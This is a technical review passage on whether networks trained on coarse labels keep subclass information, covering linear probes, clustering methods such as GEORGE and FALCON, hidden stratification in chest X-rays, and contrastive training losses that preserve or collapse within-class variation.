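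In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues probed every layer of several networks. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh layer reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, mostly compressed the features. By the last layer, the features varied appreciably in only about as many directions as there were classes.

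Masarczyk and colleagues then fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100 that the network had not trained on. In most of their experiments, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and declined from there to the output. Training on fewer classes gave a longer tunnel and a larger decline. This suggests that networks trained on coarse labels, which are fewer, might lose more subclass information in the last layers. However, they reduced the number of classes by leaving some out, whereas coarse labelling merges them, and the probed classes weren't subclasses of the training classes. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) names neural collapse in the intermediate layers as the likely cause, but leaves open whether the tunnel is universal.

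The decline does not occur in all deep networks. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that probes for 300 of the fine classes reached their maximum accuracy only at the very end of ResNet-152, a 152-layer ImageNet classifier. When the training labels are already fine, training pushes the last layers to make the fine classes readable.

A coarse-trained network is worth probing at several layers, but reporting the best layer's score exaggerates the result unless the layer is chosen on separate pictures. Mehta and Bonner avoided this by choosing each layer on 370 objects and computing the score on the other 1,484.

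### How many fine labels a probe needs

Fine labels take time and sometimes expertise to produce, so it matters how many a probe needs. In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) bound the error of a simple linear probe that averages the features of m labelled examples from each subclass and assigns a new picture to the subclass with the nearest average.

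Suppose first that m is so large that the averages are exact. Let d be the distance between the bus mean and the bicycle mean. The probe mistakes a bus for a bicycle only if the bus lies more than d/2 from its own mean in the direction of the bicycles. Variation in any other direction has no effect. If σ² is the variance of buses along the line joining the two means, define

Ṽ = σ²/d²

Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its average by a given amount, then gives

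error ≤ 4Ṽ/(1 + 4Ṽ) ≤ 4Ṽ

If the gap between the means is ten times the spread along the line, Ṽ is 0.01 and the error is at most 3.8%. The error would be far smaller for bell-shaped subclasses, but the inequality has to cover distributions of any shape. Luthra and colleagues show that 4 is the smallest possible factor without further assumptions.

With few labels, the averages themselves are wrong, and then variation in the other directions matters too. If v_bus and v_bicycle are the total variances of the two subclasses over all directions, the relevant quantity is

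V = (v_bus + v_bicycle)/d²

When m is at least 10, the upper bound on the error has additional terms, the main ones proportional to V/m and V²/m. Unlike 4Ṽ, these terms approach zero as the number of labels grows.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose there are 512 features, each varying independently within a subclass along a bell curve with standard deviation s. The table gives the approximate error of the nearest-average probe for two subclasses, calculated from these assumptions.

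| Labelled pictures per subclass | Error when the means are 10s apart | Error when the means are 2s apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 48% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 43% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 30% |
| 1,000 | below 0.0001% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 0.00003% | 16% |

With the wide gap, five labelled buses and five labelled bicycles are enough to fit a good probe. With the narrow gap, a probe fitted to ten of each appears to fail, even though a probe fitted to unlimited labels would reach 84% accuracy on the same features.

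Because Ṽ and V are ratios, neural collapse that shrinks all differences within a superclass equally would not increase the number of labels needed. More labels are needed if the gap between subclasses shrinks faster than the variation within them, which Hong and colleagues' analysis suggests might happen when a superclass has many subclasses and a shared feature. Having more subclasses also raises the error limit for each one, because the limit adds up the errors towards all the others.

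Luthra and colleagues tested their limit on pairs of ImageNet classes, using networks trained without class labels, and it closely followed the measured error. The theorem holds for any frozen features, but they did not test it on coarse-trained networks. Touvron and colleagues' results hint that V may be large in those networks, because nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet was much lower than linear accuracy. If so, a probe trained on only a few fine labels would score well below 78.1%, and the same surplus variation could prevent a clustering algorithm from finding the subclasses at all.

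## Recovering subclasses by clustering, without fine labels

A clustering algorithm can sort the features of "vehicle" images into groups without any fine labels such as "bus" or "bicycle". But it groups them only by distance, so lighting, pose and background count as much as the subclass does. A linear probe can learn from fine labels to ignore those other differences.

Suppose buses and bicycles are equally common and tightly packed, with means a distance d apart. The features also vary with lighting, in a perpendicular direction, along a bell curve with standard deviation s. The k-means algorithm chooses k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. With two centres, splitting the pictures by subclass lowers that average by d²/4, while splitting them into bright and dark lowers it by (2/π)s², or about 0.64s². So k-means separates the subclasses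 only if d is more than about 1.6s. If d equals s, it splits the pictures by lighting, although a linear probe could separate the subclasses without error.

Ward clustering is the other algorithm that matters here. It starts with every picture in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance from the cluster means. Researchers compare the resulting clusters with the true subclasses using several scores:

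- Purity labels each cluster with its most common subclass and gives the share of pictures that this labels correctly.
- Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much a picture's cluster reveals about its subclass, on a scale where random clusters average 0 and perfect ones score 1.
- The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of pictures belongs together, with the same correction for chance.
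- Clustering accuracy matches each cluster to a different subclass in the best possible way and gives the share of pictures that end up correct.

### Natural and shuffled superclasses

Nguyen and Kornblith ran the most systematic test of clusterability in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*. They used BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes into superclasses whose members share some visual features, whereas WordNet counts both umbrellas and roofs as "coverings". Their three datasets had 13, 17 and 26 superclasses, such as "spider", "bear" and "boat", each with four subclasses.

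They trained networks, mainly ResNet-50 and VGG-16, on the superclass labels for 400 epochs. They then rescaled the features of the validation images to length 1 and applied Ward clustering within each superclass. They used between one and ten times as many clusters as subclasses, to allow for structure finer than the ImageNet labels.

Clustering recovered the subclasses poorly. In a preliminary comparison on VGG-16 features, k-means and Ward clustering both had a purity between 0.36 and 0.38 on all three datasets. Each superclass had 200 validation images, and splitting them randomly into four groups of 50 would give a purity of about 0.31. AMI, which corrects for chance, was low but above zero throughout the networks.

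Nguyen and Kornblith then shuffled the dataset with 13 superclasses, so that each superclass contained four subclasses chosen at random. AMI rose sharply in both networks, with the largest gains near the output, and the same happened when they shuffled the dataset with 17 superclasses. Their interpretation matches the shared-feature explanation. The result also means that Yang and colleagues tested a favourable case when they obtained 93% accuracy by clustering, because the classes they merged were nearly arbitrary pairs.

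Fine training labels helped less on unfamiliar pictures. When Nguyen and Kornblith clustered four other datasets using features from networks trained on superclasses or on subclasses, subclass training usually gave only slightly purer clusters. The advantage was larger on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, many of which were also subclasses in the training data.

### Architectures, layers and repeated runs

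The best layer for clustering depended on the architecture. In ResNet-50, clusterability generally increased with depth and peaked at the end. In VGG-16, it peaked at the first of the three fully connected layers. Unlike VGG-16, ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training to keep them in a standard range. When Nguyen and Kornblith added it to VGG-16, the middle layers formed better clusters and the best layer moved earlier, but the highest score did not change. Layer normalisation, a related technique, had a smaller effect. They had no explanation for this pattern.

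They also tested a vision transformer, ViT-B, on the 13 superclasses. Its best AMI was lower than ResNet-50's on both the natural and the shuffled version, and lower than VGG-16's on the shuffled one. The architecture may not be the whole reason, because ViT-B was also worse at the task it was trained for. On the natural version, it recognised the superclass in 81.3% of pictures, compared with 92.2% for ResNet-50.

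Good probe accuracy does not guarantee good clusters. In ResNet-50, the accuracy of linear probes for the subclasses rose almost steadily from layer to layer, while the clustering scores fluctuated, even among layers in the same block. The two measures also ranked loss functions differently. Earlier work had found that plain cross-entropy gave the best features for linear classifiers on new datasets, but Nguyen and Kornblith got better clusters on such datasets from some of the other losses. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* points out that once a probe's accuracy has levelled off, it cannot distinguish the later layers, although their clusters may still be changing.

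The clusters are also unstable, which is a more serious problem for anyone relying on them. Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same network three times from different random starting weights. The three runs had almost the same AMI at every layer, but the ARI between runs was low for most layers, so the runs had grouped different pictures together. Shuffling the superclasses made the runs agree much more in the later layers, where the clusters also matched the true subclasses best.

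Runs can be expected to disagree somewhat when their clusters are only roughly right. Suppose two runs each put 80% of buses in one cluster and 80% of bicycles in another, with independent mistakes. Each run then has an ARI of 0.36 with the true subclasses, but the two runs agree on only 68% of the pictures, which gives an ARI of 0.13 between them. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that the networks represent different things. It is evidence, though, that the runs aren't all finding some other strong division in natural superclasses, such as indoor and outdoor pictures, instead of the subclasses. If they were, they would agree with each other while matching the true subclasses badly.

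This makes agreement between runs a useful check that requires no fine labels. But high agreement would not show that the clusters are the intended subclasses.

### Chest drains and bone X-rays

In medicine, a coarse label can hide a group of patients for whom a classifier works badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in CXR14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. One of its labels is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors usually treat by inserting a chest drain. Of the test X-rays with this label, 80% showed a drain. Oakden-Rayner's *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) adds that many of these X-rays with drains showed no other sign of the condition, probably because the treatment had worked.

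A network can therefore predict the label largely by detecting drains. The researchers tested an existing 121-layer network and measured its AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. Patients without drains most need the diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

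A radiologist found this by looking through the network's mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tried to find it automatically by running k-means on the features of all the pneumothorax test pictures, with two, three, four and five clusters. For each number of clusters, they picked the two clusters of more than 100 pictures that differed most in error rate. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart. Drains appeared in 84% of the pictures in the low-error cluster and 17% in the high-error cluster.

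The same procedure did not meaningfully separate the subclasses in MURA, a set of bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. Metal hardware appeared in 26% of the low-error cluster and 29% of the high-error cluster. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 8% and 12%, far below its 43% share of abnormal cases overall, so most cases of the disease may have been in clusters that the procedure discarded. Selecting clusters by error rate is a reasonable way to look for failures, but it can miss a subclass that clustering has partly isolated.

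### GEORGE

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, turned this idea into a method for improving classifiers, which they call GEORGE. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the coarse labels.
2. Compress the features with UMAP, a method that, like t-SNE, tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
3. Cluster the compressed features within each superclass.
4. Train a new network to reduce the average loss on whichever cluster currently has the highest loss, so that it cannot neglect a small group.

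In the third step, standard methods such as k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. The calculation at the start of this section suggests why. If a subclass makes up a share p of its superclass, separating it lowers the average squared distance by p(1 − p)d². For a subclass with a 5% share, d must be about 3.7s before k-means splits by subclass rather than by lighting, compared with 1.6s for two equal subclasses. Sohoni and colleagues therefore choose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the next nearest. They then search for more small clusters and discard any that seem spurious.

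They tested GEORGE on four tasks, each with a subclass that ordinary training handles badly:

- Waterbirds has two labels, landbird and waterbird. In training, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, so the rare subclasses are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.
- CelebA labels faces as blond or not blond, and only 6% of the blond faces are men's.
- U-MNIST separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 95% of the eights removed.
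- ISIC labels skin lesions as benign or malignant. About half of the benign pictures contain a brightly coloured patch, and the rest are harder to classify.

The next table gives performance on the worst subclass. The last column is for networks trained like GEORGE's second network, but with the true subclass labels instead of clusters.

| Task | Ordinary training | GEORGE | True subclass labels |
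|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| ISIC, no patch (AUC) | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |

GEORGE helped on three of the four tasks. On ISIC, neither GEORGE nor the true labels made a real difference. The gains are somewhat surprising given how impure the clusters were. For each difficult subclass, Sohoni and colleagues found the best-matching cluster and measured its precision (the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass) and recall (the share of the subclass that is in the cluster).

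| Subclass | Share of its superclass | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |

One cluster contained almost all the waterbirds on land, but four fifths of it was other waterbirds. Giving such a cluster extra weight still gives the rare birds extra weight, but the cluster would be much less suitable as a new category. The clusters also understated how poorly the model did on its worst subclass. The lowest accuracy on any Waterbirds cluster was 76.8%, compared with 63.3% on the worst true subclass, though the overall accuracy of 97.3% would have been far more misleading.

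### Whether uneven accuracy explains the clusters

Sohoni and colleagues argue that the neglected subclasses should be separable. If two subclasses had the same distribution of features, the network would make errors on both at the same rate, because its answer depends only on the features. A difference in accuracy therefore implies a difference in features, and a larger gap implies more separation.

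For example, suppose a network correctly labels 95% of the pictures in one subclass and 60% in another. Assigning every correctly labelled picture to the first subclass and every mislabelled one to the second would correctly place 95% of the first and 40% of the second. That averages 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

GEORGE may find subclasses only because the network performs unevenly on them, since unequal accuracy implies some separation. Its success would then be little evidence about buses and bicycles, which a network may recognise as vehicles equally well. But a network can also separate subclasses that it classifies equally accurately, as the merged CIFAR-10 classes of Yang and colleagues showed.

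The size of the gap also doesn't predict how well clustering works in the medical and GEORGE experiments. CelebA had the largest gap, with 40.3% accuracy on blond men and 95.7% overall, but the cluster for blond men had the lowest precision. On ISIC, the gap was modest, though measured in AUC rather than accuracy, with 0.922 on images without patches and 0.957 overall. Yet when Sohoni and colleagues combined the clusters without patches, precision exceeded 0.99 and recall exceeded 0.97. In MURA, the AUC was 0.98 for hardware and 0.76 for degenerative disease, and k-means isolated neither. A gap in accuracy guarantees some separation, but other properties of the features seem to determine whether the subclasses form clean clusters.

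A newer method is designed to use differences in accuracy between subclasses. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) split each class into pictures the network labels correctly and pictures it gets wrong. They retrain the network with these groups as labels and can then split the groups again. If the network almost always labels birds in Waterbirds by their background, its mistakes will mostly be birds on the wrong background. They calculate that if 95% of birds match their background and the network labels by background 98% of the time, about 72% of the birds it mislabels belong to the rare subclasses.

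After one split, the "hard" branch for landbirds contained 82% of the landbirds on water, and the one for blond faces contained 73% of the blond men. Accuracy on the worst subclass was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, both far higher than GEORGE's, but GEORGE did better on U-MNIST. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the rare subclass has features that are easy to learn. The method would not separate buses from bicycles in a network that labels both correctly.

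### Borrowed features

Clustering cannot recover a difference that the features don't contain. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that a classifier's features often suppress the irregularities that cause its errors, so clustering those features cannot reveal these failures.

One remedy is to cluster features from a different network. For CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues used BiT, which was pretrained on a very large collection of images. The precision of the blond-men cluster rose from 0.14 to 0.93, although its recall fell to 0.68. Accuracy on blond men rose to 87.3%, close to the result with true subclass labels. On the other three tasks, GEORGE worked better with the coarse-trained network's own features.

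Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, also used another network's features to audit medical classifiers. They clustered chest X-rays and skin lesions, always into 15 groups, using the audited classifier's predictions and features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. On chest X-rays, they consistently found groups on which the classifier was less than 60% accurate, while its accuracy on most groups was near 90%. Dividing patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no group that bad, and the clustered groups didn't correspond to those attributes. The skin-lesion groups matched visible properties such as colour and area.

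Some of this gap comes from including the classifier's predictions in the clustering. One group of skin lesions had 721 benign cases, 17 malignant ones and an accuracy of 5%, so the classifier must have called nearly all the benign lesions malignant. A group made up mostly of false alarms is useful for an audit, but it is weaker evidence of a natural subclass.

*Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (2025) clusters recordings, such as those of gestures and insect wingbeats, using both the signal and a map of the parts that most influenced a classifier. This recovered subclasses significantly better than clustering the signals alone.

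Success with borrowed features shows that the pictures contain an easily found division. It is not evidence that the coarse-trained network represents that division.

### Learning the subclasses during training

FALCON, the method in *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (Grcić, Gadetsky and Brbić, 2024), searches for subclasses during training instead of clustering the features of a finished network. The network has one output for each suspected subclass, and a table M records which coarse label each output belongs to. The probability of a coarse label is the sum of the probabilities of its subclasses.

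The coarse loss depends only on this sum, so it cannot separate the subclasses. FALCON therefore adds three terms to the loss. The first rewards similar predictions for pictures that are near neighbours with the same coarse label, the second rewards confident predictions, and the third rewards using all the subclasses about equally often. Training alternates between adjusting the network with M fixed and finding the best M for the network's current predictions.

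Grcić and colleagues compared FALCON with several other methods. They started every method from features learned by self-supervision on unlabeled pictures. The table gives clustering accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on a subset of ImageNet with 608 subclasses in 34 superclasses. SCAN is a clustering method that uses no coarse labels.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 47.1% | 43.6% |
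| GEORGE, then k-means on its features | 51.9% | 43.0% |
| FALCON | 59.6% | 53.4% |
| Training on fine labels | 74.5% | 79.1% |

The coarse labels contributed only part of FALCON's result. When Grcić and colleagues removed the coarse loss and the confidence term that depends on it, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 59.6% to 51.0%. When they kept the coarse loss but removed the neighbour and confidence terms, accuracy fell to 22.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing within the correct superclass. The information about subclasses therefore came mainly from the similarity between pictures, measured in self-supervised features. The 22.9% measures only the network's subclass outputs, and a probe might have found more subclass information in its features.

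A second set of coarse labels can help recover subclasses. Grcić and colleagues made alternative CIFAR-100 superclasses in which bicycles are "personal vehicles" and buses are "transit vehicles". Accuracy was 61.5% when half of the training pictures had the official coarse labels and half had the alternative ones, compared with 59.6% with only the official labels and 57.7% with only the alternative ones.

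Bonnet-Guerrini, Petersen and Ioannou-Nikolaides (2026), in *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry*, prove a related result for samples that contain the same hidden classes in different proportions. Suppose one batch of vehicle pictures is 70% buses and 30% bicycles, and another of the same size is 30% buses and 70% bicycles. An ideal classifier trained only to tell which batch a picture came from would give every bus a 0.7 probability of coming from the first batch, and every bicycle 0.3, so its output separates the two hidden classes. With an ordinary coarse label, the ideal output is the same for every vehicle, so it can't be used to tell the subclasses apart.

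### How many subclasses to look for

Most of these methods need a number of subclasses, or a rule for choosing one.

| Method | Labels required | Number of subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Coarse | Chosen by silhouette score |
| Garg and colleagues | Coarse | Up to twice as many groups after each split, until estimated accuracy on the worst group drops |
| Bissoto and colleagues | None for the clustering | Fixed at 15 groups |
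| FALCON | Coarse | Supplied, or estimated beforehand |

FALCON still works fairly well when given the wrong number of subclasses. On CIFAR-100, using a separate method's estimate of 89 subclasses instead of the true 100 lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 54.9%. On a version with 68 subclasses, supplying 50% too many lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 57.6%, while supplying 20% too few lowered it to 55.1%. Overestimating the number seems safer than underestimating it.

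Unequal subclass sizes cause more trouble, because FALCON favours subclasses of similar size. On blood cells whose subtypes vary greatly in frequency, its accuracy was 74.2% over all cells, but only 35.5% when each subtype counted equally. Even a model trained on the true subtypes reached only 59.9% by the second measure. Rare subclasses are often the ones people most need to separate, such as the patients without a chest drain.

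Several recent methods make the problem easier by using some fine labels. In *generalised category discovery*, some subclasses have labelled examples and the algorithm must find the others. *Prior-Constrained Association Learning for Fine-Grained Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) tested a way to estimate the number of classes. It estimated 76 classes for 100 bird species, 74 for 98 car models, 27 for 50 aircraft models and 228 for 342 plant species, so it merged many classes that experts distinguish. *SEAL* (2025) uses both coarse and fine classes. In its most realistic test, it had labels for only the known fine classes, a language model supplied the coarse names, and an algorithm estimated the number of classes. It still outperformed earlier methods on cars and CIFAR-100.

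*Arbor* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) addresses datasets in which most pictures have only coarse labels and some subclasses never have a fine label. Networks trained the usual way tend to assign pictures of these unseen subclasses to a labelled subclass in the same superclass. Arbor adds one extra class to each superclass to hold all its unseen subclasses. When 90% of the labels were coarse, it placed 76–85% of pictures from unseen subclasses in the correct superclass. It doesn't try to count the unseen subclasses or tell them apart. *Twofold Debiasing Enhances Fine-Grained Learning with Coarse Labels* (2025) is closer to probing, since it trains on coarse labels and then uses a few labelled examples of each subclass.

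There may also be no single correct number of subclasses. In 60% of runs on U-MNIST, GEORGE split the sevens into two styles of handwriting. In 70% of runs on ISIC, it split the benign lesions without patches into one cluster where most had needed a biopsy and one where most had not, a distinction missing from the original subclass labels. When Grcić and colleagues set FALCON to find more subclasses than ImageNet has, it divided ptarmigans by feather colour. Scoring against the original labels either counts these splits as errors or ignores them. The biopsy split matters to a doctor, while the handwriting split probably doesn't matter to anyone. The algorithm cannot tell these cases apart, so a person still has to look at the clusters, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out.

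## Training objectives that keep or remove within-class differences

Someone who expects to divide a category later can choose a training loss that preserves the differences within it. Some losses make the representations of same-label images more alike than cross-entropy does, while others add a term that keeps them distinct. None of the added terms described here requires fine labels.

### The supervised contrastive loss

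A supervised contrastive loss compares the pictures in a batch with one another. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out where its minimum lies. Suppose the network rescales each picture's features z to length 1, and let P(i) be the other pictures in the batch that share picture i's label. The loss for picture i is

−(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{j in P(i)} log [ exp(z_i·z_j/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(z_i·z_k/τ) ]

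The temperature τ, a constant often set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss changes with similarity. Minimising the loss raises a picture's similarity to pictures with the same label (the numerator) relative to its similarity to everything else in the batch (the denominator).

A shortened version of the proof shows why subclasses merge at the minimum. Let A be picture i's average similarity to the p other pictures with its label, and R its average similarity to the q pictures with different labels. Because the exponential function is convex,

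loss ≥ log [ p + q·exp(−(A − R)/τ) ]

The loss is therefore lowest when A − R is as large as possible. With many pictures per label, A is close to the mean squared length of the class means. For C equally common labels, R can be no lower than −A/(C − 1), because the squared length of the sum of the class means cannot be negative. Longer class means raise A and lower this bound on R. Since the points lie on a sphere of radius 1, a class mean reaches its maximum length of 1 only if all the points in the class coincide. If half the vehicles are buses and half are bicycles, and the two groups lie at right angles, the squared length of the vehicle mean is only ½.

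The theorem assumes that the network can map any image to any point in feature space, as the unconstrained features model does. Graf and colleagues proved that cross-entropy has the same optimum when the length of the feature vectors is limited. In their experiments, ResNet-18 networks came closer to this optimum with the contrastive loss than with cross-entropy, and their training features were packed more tightly around the class means on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

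*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves the same collapse as the 2021 theorem for a variant of the loss. The 2021 theorem covered only exact minima, which training never quite reaches, but *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) shows for related losses that nearly optimal features are also nearly collapsed. However, Xue and colleagues showed that features that collapse on the training set can still separate the subclasses of new pictures, unless the weights are also as small as possible.

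### Adding a term that keeps pictures apart

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, added a term that pushes same-label pictures away from each other. Let a_i be the features of an altered copy of picture i, such as a cropped or flipped version. The new term is

−log [ exp(z_i·a_i/τ) / Σ_{j in P(i)} exp(z_i·z_j/τ) ]

and the total loss is (1 − α) times a supervised contrastive loss plus α times this term. A picture stays close to its own altered copy but moves away from other pictures with its label. The researchers trained small vision transformers on coarse labels and then fitted linear probes for the subclasses. With CIFAR-10 grouped into animals and vehicles, the term raised accuracy on the ten original classes from 51.8% to 77.1%. With the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, it raised subclass accuracy only from 56.1% to 58.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that networks collapse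 more easily when there are fewer coarse labels, which leaves more to recover.

The gain on CIFAR-10 is large partly because plain cross-entropy reached only 71.1% there. An ordinary unsupervised contrastive term, which pushes every picture away from every other regardless of label, did slightly better than the new term when combined with cross-entropy. The combination reached 77.6% on CIFAR-10 and 60.5% on CIFAR-100.

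Spreading the pictures out does not by itself separate subclasses. If the network can place any picture anywhere, swapping the features of a bus and a bicycle (along with those of their altered copies) leaves the loss unchanged, so scattering buses and bicycles at random gives the same loss as grouping them. Altered copies help in a real network because similar pictures have similar crops, so a network that treats a picture and its crops alike also tends to place similar pictures together. When the researchers removed the alterations, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 77.1% to 41.7%, below the accuracy without the added term.

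Xue and colleagues mixed supervised and unsupervised losses:

β × (supervised loss) + (1 − β) × (unsupervised loss)

Their theory mixes the supervised loss given earlier with an unsupervised loss of the same form that pulls together only altered copies of the same picture. They proved that, in a case where each loss alone would drop either the class feature or the subclass feature, the mixture's minimum with the smallest weights can keep both. In a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, a mixture with β = 0.8 raised subclass accuracy from 26.11% to 41.37%.

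Grafit, the method of Touvron and colleagues, adds an instance loss, which rewards the network for giving similar features to altered copies of the same picture:

L_inst = −average of cos( q(g(x′)), g̃(x″) )

Here x′ and x″ are two altered copies, g computes the features, q is a small extra network, and g̃ is a copy of g whose weights follow those of g slowly. The term contains no repulsion between pictures. The coarse labels enter through a second loss,

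L_nn = −log Σ_{j with the same label} p_ij

where p_ij is proportional to exp(cos(g(x_i), g(x_j))/τ) and sums to one over all other pictures j.

This second loss, L_nn, puts much less pressure on subclasses to merge, because the sum is inside the logarithm. The loss for a bus is low if it has some close neighbours labelled "vehicle", even if they are all buses. Suppose the similarity is 1 between two buses, 0.5 between a bus and a bicycle, and 0 between a vehicle and an animal, with a temperature of 0.1 and equally common labels. Keeping buses and bicycles apart instead of merging them then raises a bus's supervised contrastive loss by about 1.8, but its L_nn by only about 0.00005.

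The next table gives subclass accuracy with and without each added term. The rows differ in network and training recipe, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

| Added term | Data and test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, class-conditional | CIFAR-10, linear probe | 51.8% | 77.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, class-conditional | CIFAR-100, linear probe | 56.1% | 58.7% |
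| Xue and colleagues, unsupervised | CIFAR-100, linear probe | 26.1% | 41.4% |
| Touvron and colleagues, instance | CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours | 72.2% | 77.7% |
| Touvron and colleagues, instance | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 55.4% | 69.1% |

The baselines for Grafit are close to the results for cross-entropy (71.8% and 54.7%), so reducing the pressure to merge made little difference until the instance term was added. The benefit also depends on the readout. A linear classifier fitted to all the ImageNet fine labels scored 77.9% on Grafit's features and 78.1% on cross-entropy features. The instance term apparently made existing subclass information easier to find by distance, which matters for clustering or when fine labels are scarce, but did not help a probe with plenty of labels.

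The choice of coarse labels still matters when a term is added to the training objective. On the iNaturalist 2018 photographs, Grafit's nearest-neighbour accuracy for 8,142 species was 15.9% when trained with no labels, 20.4% with labels for six kingdoms, 51.2% with family labels and 67.7% with species labels.

### How much variation a mixture leaves

Until recently, researchers chose the weight of the extra term mainly by trial and error. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, calculated the effect of a given weight. Their loss is (1 − α) times a supervised contrastive loss plus α times an unsupervised one. They consider m labels with n pictures each, and features of length 1.

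Let V be the average squared distance of a picture's features from its class mean. Lee and colleagues prove that, at the minimum, any two pictures with the same label have similarity s and any two with different labels have similarity d, where

s = 1 − Vn/(n − 1) and d = −(1 − V)/(m − 1)

Substituting these into the loss and setting its derivative to zero gives an equation for V:

(1 − α)[exp(1/τ) + (n − 1)exp(s/τ) + (m − 1)n·exp(d/τ)] = (n − 1)[exp(s/τ) − exp(d/τ)]

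With E = exp(m/((m − 1)τ)), the features avoid collapse only if

α > (mn − 1 + E) / (n(m − 1 + E))

For ten labels and large n, α must exceed about 0.55 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.80 at 0.9. At the usual temperature of 0.1, with 200 pictures per label, an α of 0.005 is enough.

In practice, n is the number of pictures per label in a batch, and it has a large effect. The equation gives the following values of V for ten labels and a temperature of 0.1.

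| Weight α on the unsupervised loss | V with 10 pictures per label | V with 200 pictures per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

Lee and colleagues measured V in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the results closely matched their theory. They also criticise the term that Chen and colleagues added because, on its own, it has a minimum at which pictures with the same label are further apart than pictures with different labels. They recommend the ordinary unsupervised loss instead.

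However, V measures only the amount of variation. At the theoretical minimum, every vehicle is equally far from every other vehicle, so two buses are no closer together than a bus and a bicycle. Any subclass structure must come from the network and the altered copies, which the theory leaves out. This may be why more variation helped only modestly in their largest experiment. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and fitted linear probes on 11 other datasets. Average accuracy was 68.0% with α = 0, peaked at 69.1% with α = 0.5, and fell to 63.1% with α = 1.

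### Label smoothing and squared error

Changes to an ordinary classifier's loss can also remove differences within a label. Label smoothing is a common way to make a classifier less overconfident. With C labels and smoothing ε, the target probability is 1 − ε + ε/C for the correct label and ε/C for each of the others. For 20 labels and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.905 and 0.005.

The smoothed loss is lowest when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.905 and every other label 0.005. The correct label's score must therefore exceed every other score by log(0.905/0.005), or about 5.2, on every training picture. Without smoothing, margins of 10 and 15 both give a loss close to zero, so a bus and a bicycle can have quite different scores. Smoothing removes this freedom in the directions that affect the head's output, but it does not directly constrain the other directions.

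Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (*When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, 2019) projected the features of three image networks onto planes through the head's weight vectors for three labels. Label smoothing made the clusters of training pictures much tighter but barely changed accuracy (from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, for example). At least one of the tight clusters was more spread out on CIFAR-100 test pictures.

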